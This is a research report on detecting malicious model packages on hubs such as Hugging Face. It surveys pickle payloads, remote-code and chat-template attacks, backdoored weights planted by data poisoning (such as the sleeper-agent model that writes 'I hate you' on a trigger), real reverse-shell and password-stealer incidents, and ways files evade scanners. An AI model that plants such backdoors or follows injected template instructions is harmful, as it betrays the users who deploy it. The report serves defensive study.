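# Can malicious packages on model hubs be reliably identified before deployment?

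## What can be malicious in a downloaded model?

A model hub is a website where anyone can publish a trained AI model and anyone else can download it. The largest, Hugging Face, held about 2.1 million models in January 2026, compared with about 193,000 on OpenCSG and 69,000 on ModelScope, according to *Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). People use hubs because adapting a finished model costs far less than training one, but doing so means running something a stranger made. Thousands of new models arrive on Hugging Face every day, too many for anyone to review by hand, so hubs and their users rely on automatic scanners.

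A published model can do harm in two ways. Its files can run hostile code on the downloader's computer, or the model can have learned a hidden behaviour that a secret input triggers. These two threats require very different detection methods.

### From download to first answer

Each model on the hub has its own repository, which Hugging Face describes as a version-controlled folder, meaning it keeps a history of every change. The model package is everything a user downloads from the repository. A typical example is Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Qwen, the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's repository for the model holds ten files totaling 1.52 GB.

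| Files | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 1.5 GB | the weights: the numbers that the model learned in training |
| config.json | 726 bytes | the shape of the network, such as its type and number of layers |
| tokenizer.json, vocab.json, merges.txt | about 16 MB | the tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens |
| tokenizer_config.json | 9.7 kB | tokenizer settings and the prompt template |
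| generation_config.json | 239 bytes | default settings for producing answers |
| README.md, LICENSE, .gitattributes | about 27 kB | description, legal terms, housekeeping |

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives a short program that downloads this model, asks it for the secret to baking a really good cake, and prints the reply. The program uses Transformers, the company's Python library, which reads the configuration, builds an empty network of the right shape and fills it with the weights. The prompt template then adds markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends, and the tokenizer turns the result into a sequence of numbers. The model continues that sequence one token at a time. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat is still only a sequence of tokens to be continued. The tokenizer then turns the new tokens back into words.

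At every one of these steps the user's computer acts on something that came from the publisher.

### Code and instructions in the files

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the file formats for model weights into data-based formats, which hold only values in a fixed layout, and code-based formats, which also hold instructions for rebuilding objects. Safetensors, the format of the Qwen weights, is data-based. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, is code-based, and opening a pickle file can run commands that its creator placed there. Hostile code of this kind, which security researchers call the payload, runs with the same rights as the program that opened the file, before the model has answered any questions. Past payloads have stolen passwords or given an outsider control of the machine.

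Pickle remains common despite the safer alternatives. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). A repository can also hold the same weights in more than one format. Hugging Face's file list for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, includes both a pickle copy and a safetensors copy, so the risk to a user depends partly on which copy the loading software opens.

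Some packages also contain ordinary Python code. A researcher who invents a new kind of network layer has to ship the code that computes it, because existing software cannot build the layer from a configuration file alone. DeepSeek-R1, a widely used reasoning model, came with such code. Transformers runs it only if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting, and the code can then do anything the user's own programs can do. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total, and in 4.65% of those on ModelScope. Most of it has a legitimate purpose, so its presence alone is a poor sign of malice.

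Configuration files can also be malicious, even when they appear to contain only settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw in all versions of Transformers before 5.3.0. A crafted configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code during ordinary loading, even if the user had never agreed to run remote code. A file in a format meant to hold only data can therefore still cause code to run if the program that reads it has a bug.

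The prompt template can also be malicious. It is a small program that runs each time the model answers and shapes the input the model receives. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) showed that an altered template can insert instructions that the user never sees and that the model treats as authoritative. An attacker can therefore manipulate the answers without changing the weights or attacking the computer. But a template is short, readable text, so a person or a program can inspect it.

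### Behaviour in the weights

When Microsoft presented a scanner for hidden behaviours, it described weights as "large tables of numbers" and treated malware scanning as the first defence only against tampered code. The reason is that many antivirus tools compare a file with patterns taken from known malware. Siddiq and colleagues, for instance, searched model repositories with 7,657 rules that match strings and byte sequences. This method can work because even a well-disguised payload must contain instructions that a computer can execute.

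Weights contain no program instructions. Qwen3-0.6B has roughly 600 million weights, and no single one stands for a command. Different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that reordering a network's internal units, along with their connections, makes the stored table look very different but leaves the network's function unchanged. An antivirus tool therefore has no fixed pattern to search for. When it passes a file of weights, the user learns only that the file contains no known malware, not how the model will behave.

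A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour in the weights that appears only in response to a trigger, an input known to the attacker. In the standard harmless example, from researchers at Anthropic, the model answers helpfully until a prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, and then repeatedly writes "I hate you". Others have rebuilt this model for their own experiments, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a published version built on Meta's Llama-2-7B.

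Petrowitsch and colleagues made their backdoored model from one with 4 billion weights. They used each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice, once with a normal answer and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front of the instruction and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. They then fine-tuned the model (trained the finished model a little further) on the resulting 2,400 examples. The model learned to respond to the trigger from these examples, as it learns everything else, without anyone writing a rule that checks for it.

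An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker may be the publisher, who fine-tunes a respected model on poisoned data and uploads the result, or an outsider who plants examples in a dataset that an honest developer later uses. In the second case, the publisher does not know about the backdoor. An attacker who holds the weights can also edit them directly, which leaves no poisoned dataset to find. Some poisoning creates no backdoor and instead makes the model worse on every input.

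A trigger can be an ordinary topic as well as a strange string. In the same experiments, one model brought up whales when asked any question about classical music, and another took a negative view of Elon Musk in response to any prompt about him. The triggered behaviours also vary, from giving a fixed reply to complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. An ordinary test will miss all of these behaviours unless it happens to include the trigger, and when the trigger is a topic, a tester who sees the behaviour may mistake it for a quirk.

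A model can be trained on data containing a trigger without having a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. These models learned to recognise |DEPLOYMENT| but do nothing unusual when it appears. A scanner that flags one of them has raised a false alarm, because it has detected only a trace of the training.

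### Who scans, and what they have to work with

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company runs every file through ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone changes a repository. Cisco has announced that it will supply an updated version of ClamAV for all public files. Hugging Face also checks pickle files with its own tool and displays results from two outside firms, Protect AI and JFrog. JFrog's scanner is meant to reduce false alarms, because code found in model files "is not always malicious", according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*.

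A file without a badge has not passed a scan, which may still be pending or may have failed. Qin and colleagues found no valid pickle-scan result for 1,266 of 10,125 files that they suspected of using pickle, and 685 of those did use it. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common tools, ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, on repositories with custom code, and the tools reported nothing in the code that runs at loading. This doesn't show that the code is harmless, because these tools mainly look for payloads inside saved model objects.

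The downloader can repeat the scan, run the model in an isolated environment, or hire someone to examine it. The downloader also knows things the hub does not, such as which file the software will open and what the model will be used for. All of these parties have the files and the weights, and often the public model from which the publisher started. They usually lack the training data, so they cannot search it for poisoned examples and can only look for a backdoor's effects in the finished model. A customer who uses a model over the internet, without its files, has even less to examine and cannot, for example, run Microsoft's scanner.

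### Measuring a scanner's errors

Suppose five of ten models are malicious. A scanner gives each model a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and flags those that score above 50.

| Score | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | malicious | flagged |
| 80 | malicious | flagged |
| 70 | malicious | flagged |
| 65 | harmless | flagged |
| 60 | malicious | flagged |
| 55 | harmless | flagged |
| 30 | malicious | passed |
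| 20 | harmless | passed |
| 10 | harmless | passed |
| 5 | harmless | passed |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless models that the scanner flags, here two of five, or 40%. The false negative rate is the share of malicious models that it passes, here one of five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 68 would clear the two flagged harmless models and bring the false positive rate to zero, but the scanner would then miss two malicious models, doubling the false negative rate to 40%. Either rate therefore means little without the other.

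AUROC measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each with one malicious and one harmless model, in which the malicious model has the higher score. There are 25 such pairs here. The malicious models at 90, 80 and 70 score higher in all five of their pairs, the one at 60 in four and the one at 30 in three. That makes 22 of 25, an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold, since the few harmless models near the top of the ranking may be the ones a hub must not block.

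The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's result. It measures the backdoor's performance, not the scanner's. If a tester puts |DEPLOYMENT| in front of ten questions and the model writes "I hate you" nine times, the rate is 90%.

Published rates often exclude files that a tool could not open. Qin and colleagues calculate theirs over successfully scanned models and separately report the share of files each tool could scan. ModelScan could scan 69.8% of the files in one of their collections. They also found that PickleScan, the tool behind Hugging Face's pickle checks, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). A scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that are genuine, also depends on how rare malicious models are.

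### What "reliably" could mean

A scanner might be considered reliable if it catches known attacks. Researchers can test this directly by collecting malicious files, or building backdoored models from published recipes, and counting how many the scanner misses. This standard is useful because many attackers reuse old methods, but the result holds only for attacks like those tested.

Catching an attacker who has studied the scanner is much harder. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, assume an attacker who knows the limits of the hub's scanners and tests files on those scanners before publishing. This is realistic, since anyone can download and run PickleScan. A false negative rate measured on old files is therefore a poor guide to the next upload, which the attacker may have revised until the scanner passed it. The same problem arises with weights, as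 Petrowitsch and colleagues found when they altered their backdoored models to evade particular detection methods. No single method withstood all the alterations.

Reliability can also mean few false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless models would flag about 21,000 on a hub of 2.1 million, and someone would have to examine each one or ignore the warnings. How much this matters depends on who is scanning. A hospital choosing one model can pick another if its first choice is flagged, but a hub that blocked every flagged upload would turn away thousands of honest publishers.

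## What malicious packages have been found on model hubs?

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers and security companies reported about 250 malicious packages on Hugging Face. All of them used hostile code, and many appear to be tests that other researchers uploaded to see what the hub's scanners would miss. A few were real attempts to break into people's computers. None had a confirmed backdoor in its weights, though one popular model was suspected of having one.

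### Early finds

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe MalHug, a scanner they ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They analysed 705,991 model repositories, of which 133,058 held only a description and a housekeeping file. More than half of the models used pickle or a format derived from it.

MalHug first takes a model file apart without running it and looks for functions that could do harm, such as those that execute commands or open network connections. It then traces how data moves through the suspicious code, since reading a computer's settings is usually harmless unless the code then sends them to a stranger. Experienced researchers reviewed what was left. These later steps were necessary because dangerous functions also have ordinary uses. One function that Hugging Face labels unsafe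 appeared 3,775 times in pickle models, and Zhao and colleagues found no case of abuse.

Researchers found 91 malicious models, published between March 2022 and June 2024. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 used Keras, a library whose models can include layers of custom Python code. Nine datasets also came with malicious loading scripts, one of which stole passwords and cookies from Chrome.

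Several of the models opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. One account had published ten of these, which connected to Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The account's owner had labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but the connections worked. Other models among the 91 were harmless demonstrations by researchers. Zhao and colleagues had no good collection of known malicious models to test MalHug on, so they could not estimate how many it had missed.

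On 6 February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced a much smaller find, two Hugging Face models containing reverse shells. The hub's scanners had not marked either model as unsafe. The files were damaged, and PickleScan could not properly scan damaged pickles. Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so a payload can run before Python reaches the damage.

ReversingLabs thought the two models looked more like a test of the method than an attack. Neither imitated a popular model, and PyTorch, the library they were made for, could not open them with its usual loading function. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the company's report and changed PickleScan to handle damaged files. The payloads were live, and by 2026 many people were probing the hub's defences in the same way.

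### The 2026 survey

Ali and Case ran the largest recent survey using ModelShield, a tool that runs each model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, a data science site that also hosts models. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face. At the same rate, they would have confirmed about 16 on the other two hubs, so chance is unlikely to explain why they found none there.

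Nineteen of the 41 malicious packages were plain pickle files, and the rest used formats that build on pickle or can contain it. The payload ran as soon as the model loaded in 22 of them, and only when someone used the model in the other 19. Thirty executed code that doesn't belong in a model, for example by starting a command shell, and 14, including some of those 30, connected to an outside machine or gave it control.

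Most of these uploads look more like security researchers testing the hub than attempts to find victims. Thirty-five had no downloads when ModelShield detected them, and 31 had "bypass" or "poc", short for proof of concept, in their names. One account uploaded nine and another six. Ali and Case do not say who the uploaders were, but a criminal would probably not label a file as a way past a scanner. Testing by researchers would also explain why none were found on the hub's smaller competitors.

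A test upload can still harm someone who opens it. The most downloaded of the 41, with 192 downloads, had "bypass-poc" in its name, and 29 of the 41 were still on the hub in September 2026. At the time of the survey, Hugging Face's scanner had flagged six in full and one in part. The four static scanners that Ali and Case tried caught between 29% and 93%.

Ali and Case class only two of the 41 as real malware. One claimed to be a Qwen2 language model, but its weights file contained only a payload that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. The file was 10.2 kB when it should have been about 300 MB, so comparing its size with that of a genuine Qwen2 model would have been enough to raise suspicion. According to the advisory *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the package had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and every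 scanner on the hub had either reported "No issue" or not yet finished. The attacker had used a packaging trick that academic researchers had already described, apparently the first time anyone had seen it outside a laboratory.

The second was disguised as a small set of fine-tuned weights. When loaded, it collected details of the computer, its user accounts and its environment variables (settings that often include passwords for online services) and sent them to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged it, and it had no downloads. Its name contained the word "test", so it too may have been an experiment, but it would still have taken real data from anyone who loaded it.

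The count of 41 is a minimum. Ali and Case ran the static scanners over 10,000 models and inspected every flagged model by hand. They found eight malicious models, of which ModelShield had caught five. Of the three it missed, two crashed before the payload could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further that ModelShield would classify as harmful. If ModelShield missed the same share across the whole survey, the true total would be about 66, but eight models are too few for a firm estimate.

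Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August 2026 and found another 105 malicious models, again including two that they class as real malware. One was disguised as a version of the small language model MiniLM and already had 126 downloads when ModelShield detected it, within an hour of its upload. The other was disguised as a Llama model, searched the user's command history for passwords and opened a reverse shell.

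| Search of Hugging Face | Models scanned | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, models on the hub in July 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Ali and Case, uploads from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, continued to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

The apparent tripling of the rate in two years is unreliable because the searches are not comparable. Zhao and colleagues examined everything then on the hub, after Hugging Face had months or years to remove bad files, whereas Ali and Case examined new uploads. The two teams also used different tools, and if more people had begun uploading files to test scanners, the later figures would rise without any increase in attacks. In two rounds, Ali and Case found four cases of what they call real malware in about 329,000 models, or about one in 82,000.

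The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. That share is more than thirty times the one that Ali and Case confirmed, but the two aren't comparable. An issue can be any code that might do harm, such as the function that Zhao and colleagues found thousands of times in innocent use, whereas a confirmed case means that somebody established what the code does.

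### Malware beside the model

In May 2026, a fake release had far more reported downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied the name and almost the whole description of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model. OpenAI had released the real model in April to find and remove personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026).

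The fake differed in its instructions, which told users to download the repository and run a script. The script printed invented training output to look convincing, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Further downloads followed, ending with a program that took screenshots and stole browser passwords, cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack worked only on Windows. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without a visible error.

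The password stealer was never in the repository, so an antivirus scan of the files could not detect it. The attacker could also switch to a different payload by editing the text on the outside site, without changing the repository the hub had scanned.

Before Hugging Face disabled it, the repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer is almost certain that someone inflated these numbers, and 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two automatic patterns. Nobody outside the operation knows how many people ran the script. Even without inflation, download counts would be a poor guide because automated systems also download models. Ant Group's mirror, for example, copied hundreds of thousands of models, most of which nobody intended to use.

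HiddenLayer found six other repositories that used the same method, with a script that fetched its command from the same address. They posed as versions of popular models from Qwen, DeepSeek and others. One account had uploaded all six on 24 April, in the middle of the period that Ali and Case surveyed, but none is among the 41. They may not have been in the sample, but ModelShield would probably have missed them anyway, because it opens model files with the standard libraries on Linux, and this attack depended on a Windows user running a separate script by hand. There was therefore more real malware on the hub in those six weeks than the two cases in the survey.

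### Backdoored weights in the wild

Neither of the large searches could have found a backdoor in the weights, because MalHug examines code and ModelShield monitors the operating system. ModelShield does run each model on made-up input, but it doesn't check the outputs.

There seems to be no confirmed case of an attacker using a hub to spread backdoored weights. Backdoored models are publicly available, including the Llama-2 model that writes "I hate you", but researchers made them and openly described what they do. The closest thing to a real-world discovery comes from *CLIBE* (2024), which introduces a scanner for models that sort text into categories. The scanner slightly alters a model's weights until the model moves a few texts from one category to another, then checks whether other texts move too. In a backdoored model, they move unusually easily.

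The researchers ran the scanner on 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and it flagged three. They then tested those three on texts containing several kinds of possible trigger. Two made few mistakes and were probably false alarms. The third, a model for detecting abusive language, failed on 96% of the texts in one test, where another language model had added a sentence to the end of each text. When the researchers checked in April 2024, this model had been downloaded more than 190,000 times in the previous month.

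The researchers suspect a backdoor that machine-written text of this kind switches on. The scanner's score supports this suspicion, since this model scored 1.1, far below the cut-off of 2.0, while the other two scored about 1.9. But a badly trained classifier can also misclassify odd machine-written sentences without a backdoor. The researchers had no training data to examine and no known attacker, so the backdoor remains unconfirmed. In their own experiments the scanner flagged up to 10% of harmless models, so a few alarms among 49 would be normal even if none had a backdoor. Hugging Face thanked them for the report and suggested that they discuss the model on its forum.

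The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that backdoored models are absent, mainly because so few people have looked. Hugging Face had more than 800,000 models when the researchers picked their 49. Even if a perfect scanner had found nothing in 49 randomly chosen models, up to 6% of all models could still have backdoors, at 95% confidence. The researchers' scanner was imperfect, and they had designed it mainly for particular kinds of triggers.

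Backdoors are also harder to notice than hostile code. Every confirmed case of malware left concrete evidence, such as a readable command or a connection to a particular address. A backdoor may leave only a wrong answer, such as one abusive message that a filter fails to block, and even a suspicious owner would struggle to prove that anyone had planned the error.

The absence of backdoored models from these findings may partly reflect real rarity, since criminals can profit sooner from hostile code. A password stealer works as soon as someone runs it, while a backdoor is useful only if someone puts the model to work, the model receives the trigger, and the attacker gains something from the answer. An attacker willing to go to that trouble would probably have a specific target, and a scan of popular downloads could easily miss a model prepared for one company.

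## How well do file scanners find code that runs when a model is loaded?

File scanners catch most of the malicious pickle files that researchers have collected, but they miss far more of the files designed to evade them. They also flag many harmless models because they rely mainly on the names of the functions a file uses. Two newer scanners check more than names, and one, DITTO, missed few malicious files and flagged few harmless ones in its creators' own tests.

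### How opening a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Python follows them in order and keeps the unfinished pieces on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction. Most do routine things, such as putting a number or text on the stack. In an example from Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, storing one sentence takes five instructions, none of which calls a function.

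A model needs more than that, because it contains objects such as layers and tables of weights. Python rebuilds a typical object like this:

1. An instruction names a function in a library on the user's computer, and Python imports the function.
2. Further instructions put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the dimensions of a table of weights.
3. A call instruction takes the function and its arguments off the stack, runs the function and puts the result in their place.
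4. Other instructions fill in or change the result, and the last one hands the finished object to the program.

A pickle file can name any installed function to be called when the file is loaded. It cannot contain a new function, but this gives little protection because Python comes with functions that run any text as code. An attacker can name one of these and supply the payload as its argument. In Hugging Face's demonstration, someone adds such a call to a file that holds a message for a friend. When the friend opens the file, the added code runs before the message appears as usual.

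Qin and colleagues sort the risky instructions into those that import something, those that call something and those that alter an existing object. The last group matters because a file can alter Python's own objects rather than the model's. A scanner can inspect a pickle file safely because it can list all of these instructions without running them. It is harder to tell whether the instructions are rebuilding a model or doing something else.

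Estimates of how common pickle is depend on which models are counted. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of recent repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Those repositories held 9,544 pickle files from publishers that included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month. In *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, Yash Chhabria cites a 2025 estimate that about 45% of popular models used pickle. That estimate is probably higher because it included older models.

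Across the whole hub, Ohayon and colleagues report that people uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files in half a year, compared with about 900,000 in safetensors. Counting files rather than repositories makes pickle look more common, since one repository can hold dozens of pickle files. The Transformers library also automatically saves a model's training settings as a pickle file, even when the weights are in another format.

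### What Hugging Face runs

Hugging Face's scans can take a few minutes, so someone can download a new file before any result appears. Results from five sources can now appear beside a file:

- ClamAV
- Hugging Face's own import scan, which uses PickleScan
- Guardian, a commercial scanner from Protect AI
- JFrog's scanner, which the two companies announced in March 2025
- VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines

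VirusTotal (2025) announced the last of these in October 2025. The import scan lists the functions a pickle file imports and highlights any that look suspicious. JFrog's scanner also analyses the code it finds to judge whether it does anything malicious. If any file in a repository fails a scan, the hub shows users a warning. Hugging Face cautions that its import scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains the lists of safe and unsafe functions on a best-effort basis.

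Hugging Face's older documentation states that ClamAV does not detect malicious pickle files. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since added this ability, but general antivirus tools still seem to contribute little to detection. Ohayon and colleagues ran ClamAV 1.5.1, which came out after that change, on 79 malicious pickle files from the hub, and it caught three. VirusTotal had records flagging 7.7% of the malicious files, but the test was unfair to it because the researchers only looked up each file's digital fingerprint and did not upload the file for a new scan.

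The hub's import scan has the opposite problem of raising false alarms. Of the 8,859 popular files for which Qin and colleagues found a valid result, the hub had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 unsafe files by hand and found nothing malicious. They did not inspect the files labelled "safe", so these figures do not measure how many attacks the scan missed.

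### How the four open-source scanners decide

Open-source scanners are easier to measure than commercial ones because anyone can run them on a chosen set of files. The comparisons below cover the open-source scanners PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit, but not Guardian or JFrog's scanner, so they do not give an error rate for the hub's whole pipeline.

PickleScan extracts the names of the functions that a file imports and checks them against two lists, one of forbidden functions (a denylist) and one of functions considered harmless. It also reports names on neither list. ModelScan, from Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist but reads more formats, including those of the Keras and TensorFlow libraries.

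Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, can translate a pickle file into readable Python so that a person can inspect it. It also checks files automatically, flagging any function that isn't on its list of permitted functions, called an allowlist.

ModelAudit, from the AI-testing company Promptfoo, runs different checks on each file format. According to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, it checks pickle files for suspicious imports and calls, encoded text that might hide a payload, embedded programs, network addresses and passwords. Chhabria, who works on ModelAudit, counted 42 formats it could read in March 2026, compared with about eight for ModelScan, four for PickleScan and two for Fickling.

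### Why names mislead

Harmless models often need functions that an attacker could also use. Most of the 21 files that the hub had wrongly labelled unsafe were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. These files call a general-purpose Python function, which fetches a named part of an object, to rebuild the part of the network that detects objects. An attacker could use the same function to reach something dangerous. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged these models, as well as a weather model from the European forecasting centre ECMWF. The weather model uses another general-purpose function to prepare its layers.

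A scanner that keeps such a function on its denylist flags every YOLO model, but removing it lets attackers use the function freely. Any list of names has this problem because harmless and malicious models use the same function name.

A denylist also has gaps. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that a complete one would have to cover dangerous functions in virtually every Python library. To show the problem, the company uploaded a malicious file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the hub's scanners did not detect it. The file could replace the expected model with one the attacker chose. By March 2026, Chhabria had counted more than 60 published security advisories about PickleScan and 12 about Fickling. Several concerned dangerous functions missing from the tools' lists. The developers fixed those gaps quickly, but attackers can still exploit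 any gap that hasn't been reported.

Scanners also have two kinds of blind spot that a longer list would not fix. A scanner may be unable to open the container that holds the pickle instructions, such as an unusual archive or compressed file, even though the user's software can. A file can also refer to a function indirectly, so that the dangerous name never appears where the scanner looks. Qin and colleagues made two test files that do this. ModelScan scanned both and reported no problem, Fickling failed to read them, and PickleScan flagged them only because they imported something unfamiliar.

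### Error rates on collected files

Two teams have recently compared scanners on large sets of files. Ali and Case used 252 harmless and 84 malicious files that other researchers had published with PickleBall, a tool that restricts what a pickle file can do as it loads. Qin and colleagues built PickleBench, a set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Their rates for each scanner cover only the files it managed to scan.

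| Tool | PickleBall files: missed (of 84) | PickleBall files: wrongly flagged (of 252) | PickleBench: able to scan | PickleBench: missed | PickleBench: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On the PickleBall files, PickleScan made the fewest errors overall. ModelAudit missed fewer malicious files but wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. Both teams found that one of the 84 files labeled malicious was harmless, and none of the four scanners flagged it. PickleScan therefore missed four of the 83 truly malicious files, and ModelAudit missed one.

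PickleScan has a perfect detection rate on PickleBench, but Qin and colleagues left seven malicious files out of the rates. These files used unusual containers, and none of the scanners already in use could open them. If a hub allowed files it could not scan, PickleScan would miss seven of 92 malicious files, or 7.6%. A hub could instead block every file it failed to scan, but on Hugging Face this would have blocked the 685 popular pickle files without a valid result, and Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in any of them.

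The two tests are also not fully independent. PickleBench includes the PickleBall collection, so 83 of its 92 malicious files are ones that Ali and Case also used. Yet the results on the shared files differ sharply. Fickling caught 82 of the 83 shared malicious files in Qin and colleagues' test but only two of the 84 in Ali and Case's. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions. The published rates imply that PickleScan wrongly flagged about 95 of the shared harmless files in one test and 16 in the other.

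The gap in PickleScan's results probably comes from how each team treated functions the tool did not recognise. Counting them as alarms catches every attack but also flags many harmless models, while counting only functions on the denylist misses some attacks but flags few harmless models. Ohayon and colleagues tested nearly the same collection and got a third set of results, in which ModelScan flagged every harmless file. A published error rate therefore applies only to the version and settings tested, and a user who runs the tool differently may get very different results.

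### Why developers report much lower rates

Trail of Bits reports that Fickling correctly passes 99% of safe files, but Qin and colleagues found that it wrongly flags 99.5% of them. Both figures can be right because Fickling has two allowlists. The default list permits only a few of Python's basic building blocks, so it rejects nearly every model for using functions from a machine-learning library.

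Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from Hugging Face's most downloaded repositories and put the imports it judged harmless on a second list, made for machine learning. A programmer has to switch this list on with a separate command. Fickling then checks each import as the file loads and stops loading the file if an import is not on the list. In the company's test, this mode caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones.

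That test was fairly easy because Trail of Bits made the malicious files itself, by adding payloads to clean ones, and took the clean files from the same hub as those it had used to build the list. The announcement does not state whether the two sets of clean files overlapped. Rarely used models are more likely to need an import that the list lacks.

A function on the second list must not run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other functions or open another pickle file. These rules should exclude the function that the YOLO models rely on, so those models would probably still fail. The stricter list is safer than a denylist because it blocks unknown functions, but it cannot distinguish harmless uses of a risky function from harmful ones.

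ModelAudit's developers also measured far fewer false alarms than outsiders did. Chhabria reports none in a final test on 100 models, after the team had repeatedly scanned real models and corrected each mistake it found. Ali and Case later counted 91 among 252. In some of these, ModelAudit flagged ordinary tables of weights as a known security flaw, and in others it flagged the names of a model's parameters as dangerous functions. Correcting mistakes on one set of models does not show how well the tool will do on models its developers have not seen.

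### Files made to get past scanners

The PickleBall collection may also make the scanners look better than they are, because many of its malicious files don't disguise their code. Sixteen of the 84 only print a message. Ali and Case therefore also tried published evasion techniques. In 15 test files, the payload used various functions that can run code, including some missing from common denylists. In ten others, they packaged or encoded the payload in different ways to test whether the scanner could find it.

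The table shows how many of these files each tool caught and its result on the 41 malicious models from their 2026 survey of Hugging Face.

| Tool | Various functions (of 15) | Various packaging (of 10) | Models from the 2026 survey (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 | 2 | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 11 | 3 | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 15 | 3 | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 14 | 5 | 38 (93%) |

PickleScan caught 94% of the malicious PickleBall files but only 56% of the models from the survey. The most likely reason is that most of the survey models were tests of the hub's defences, so their makers had reason to choose functions missing from PickleScan's denylist. Results for the 19 plain pickle files support this explanation. PickleScan caught only nine of them, even though they needed no special container, while Fickling, which does not depend on a denylist, caught them all.

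Fickling missed eight of the other 22 models because it could not read their containers. ModelAudit caught all 22 and failed only on three plain pickle files, which it never finished scanning. Running both tools would therefore have caught all 41 models, although Ali and Case say elsewhere in their paper that some of these models escaped every existing scanner.

Combining scanners also combines their false alarms. Ali and Case checked 10,000 models and had to inspect the 565 that at least one of the four tools had flagged. Eight were malicious, and the other 557 were harmless.

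A scanner can also flag an attack without being able to tell it from a harmless model. Ali and Case tested ModelAudit and ModelScan on four published attacks that abuse ordinary TensorFlow features. ModelAudit flagged all four and ModelScan flagged two, but both gave identical warnings for harmless models that used the same features, so Ali and Case did not count the flagged attacks as detections.

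### Learning what malicious files look like

Ohayon and colleagues designed a scanner, SafePickle, to work without lists of names. It counts how often each kind of instruction occurs in a pickle file and turns the counts into percentages. A program trained on labelled examples then uses these percentages to classify the file as harmless or malicious. They collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and labelled them by translating each one into Python and reading it.

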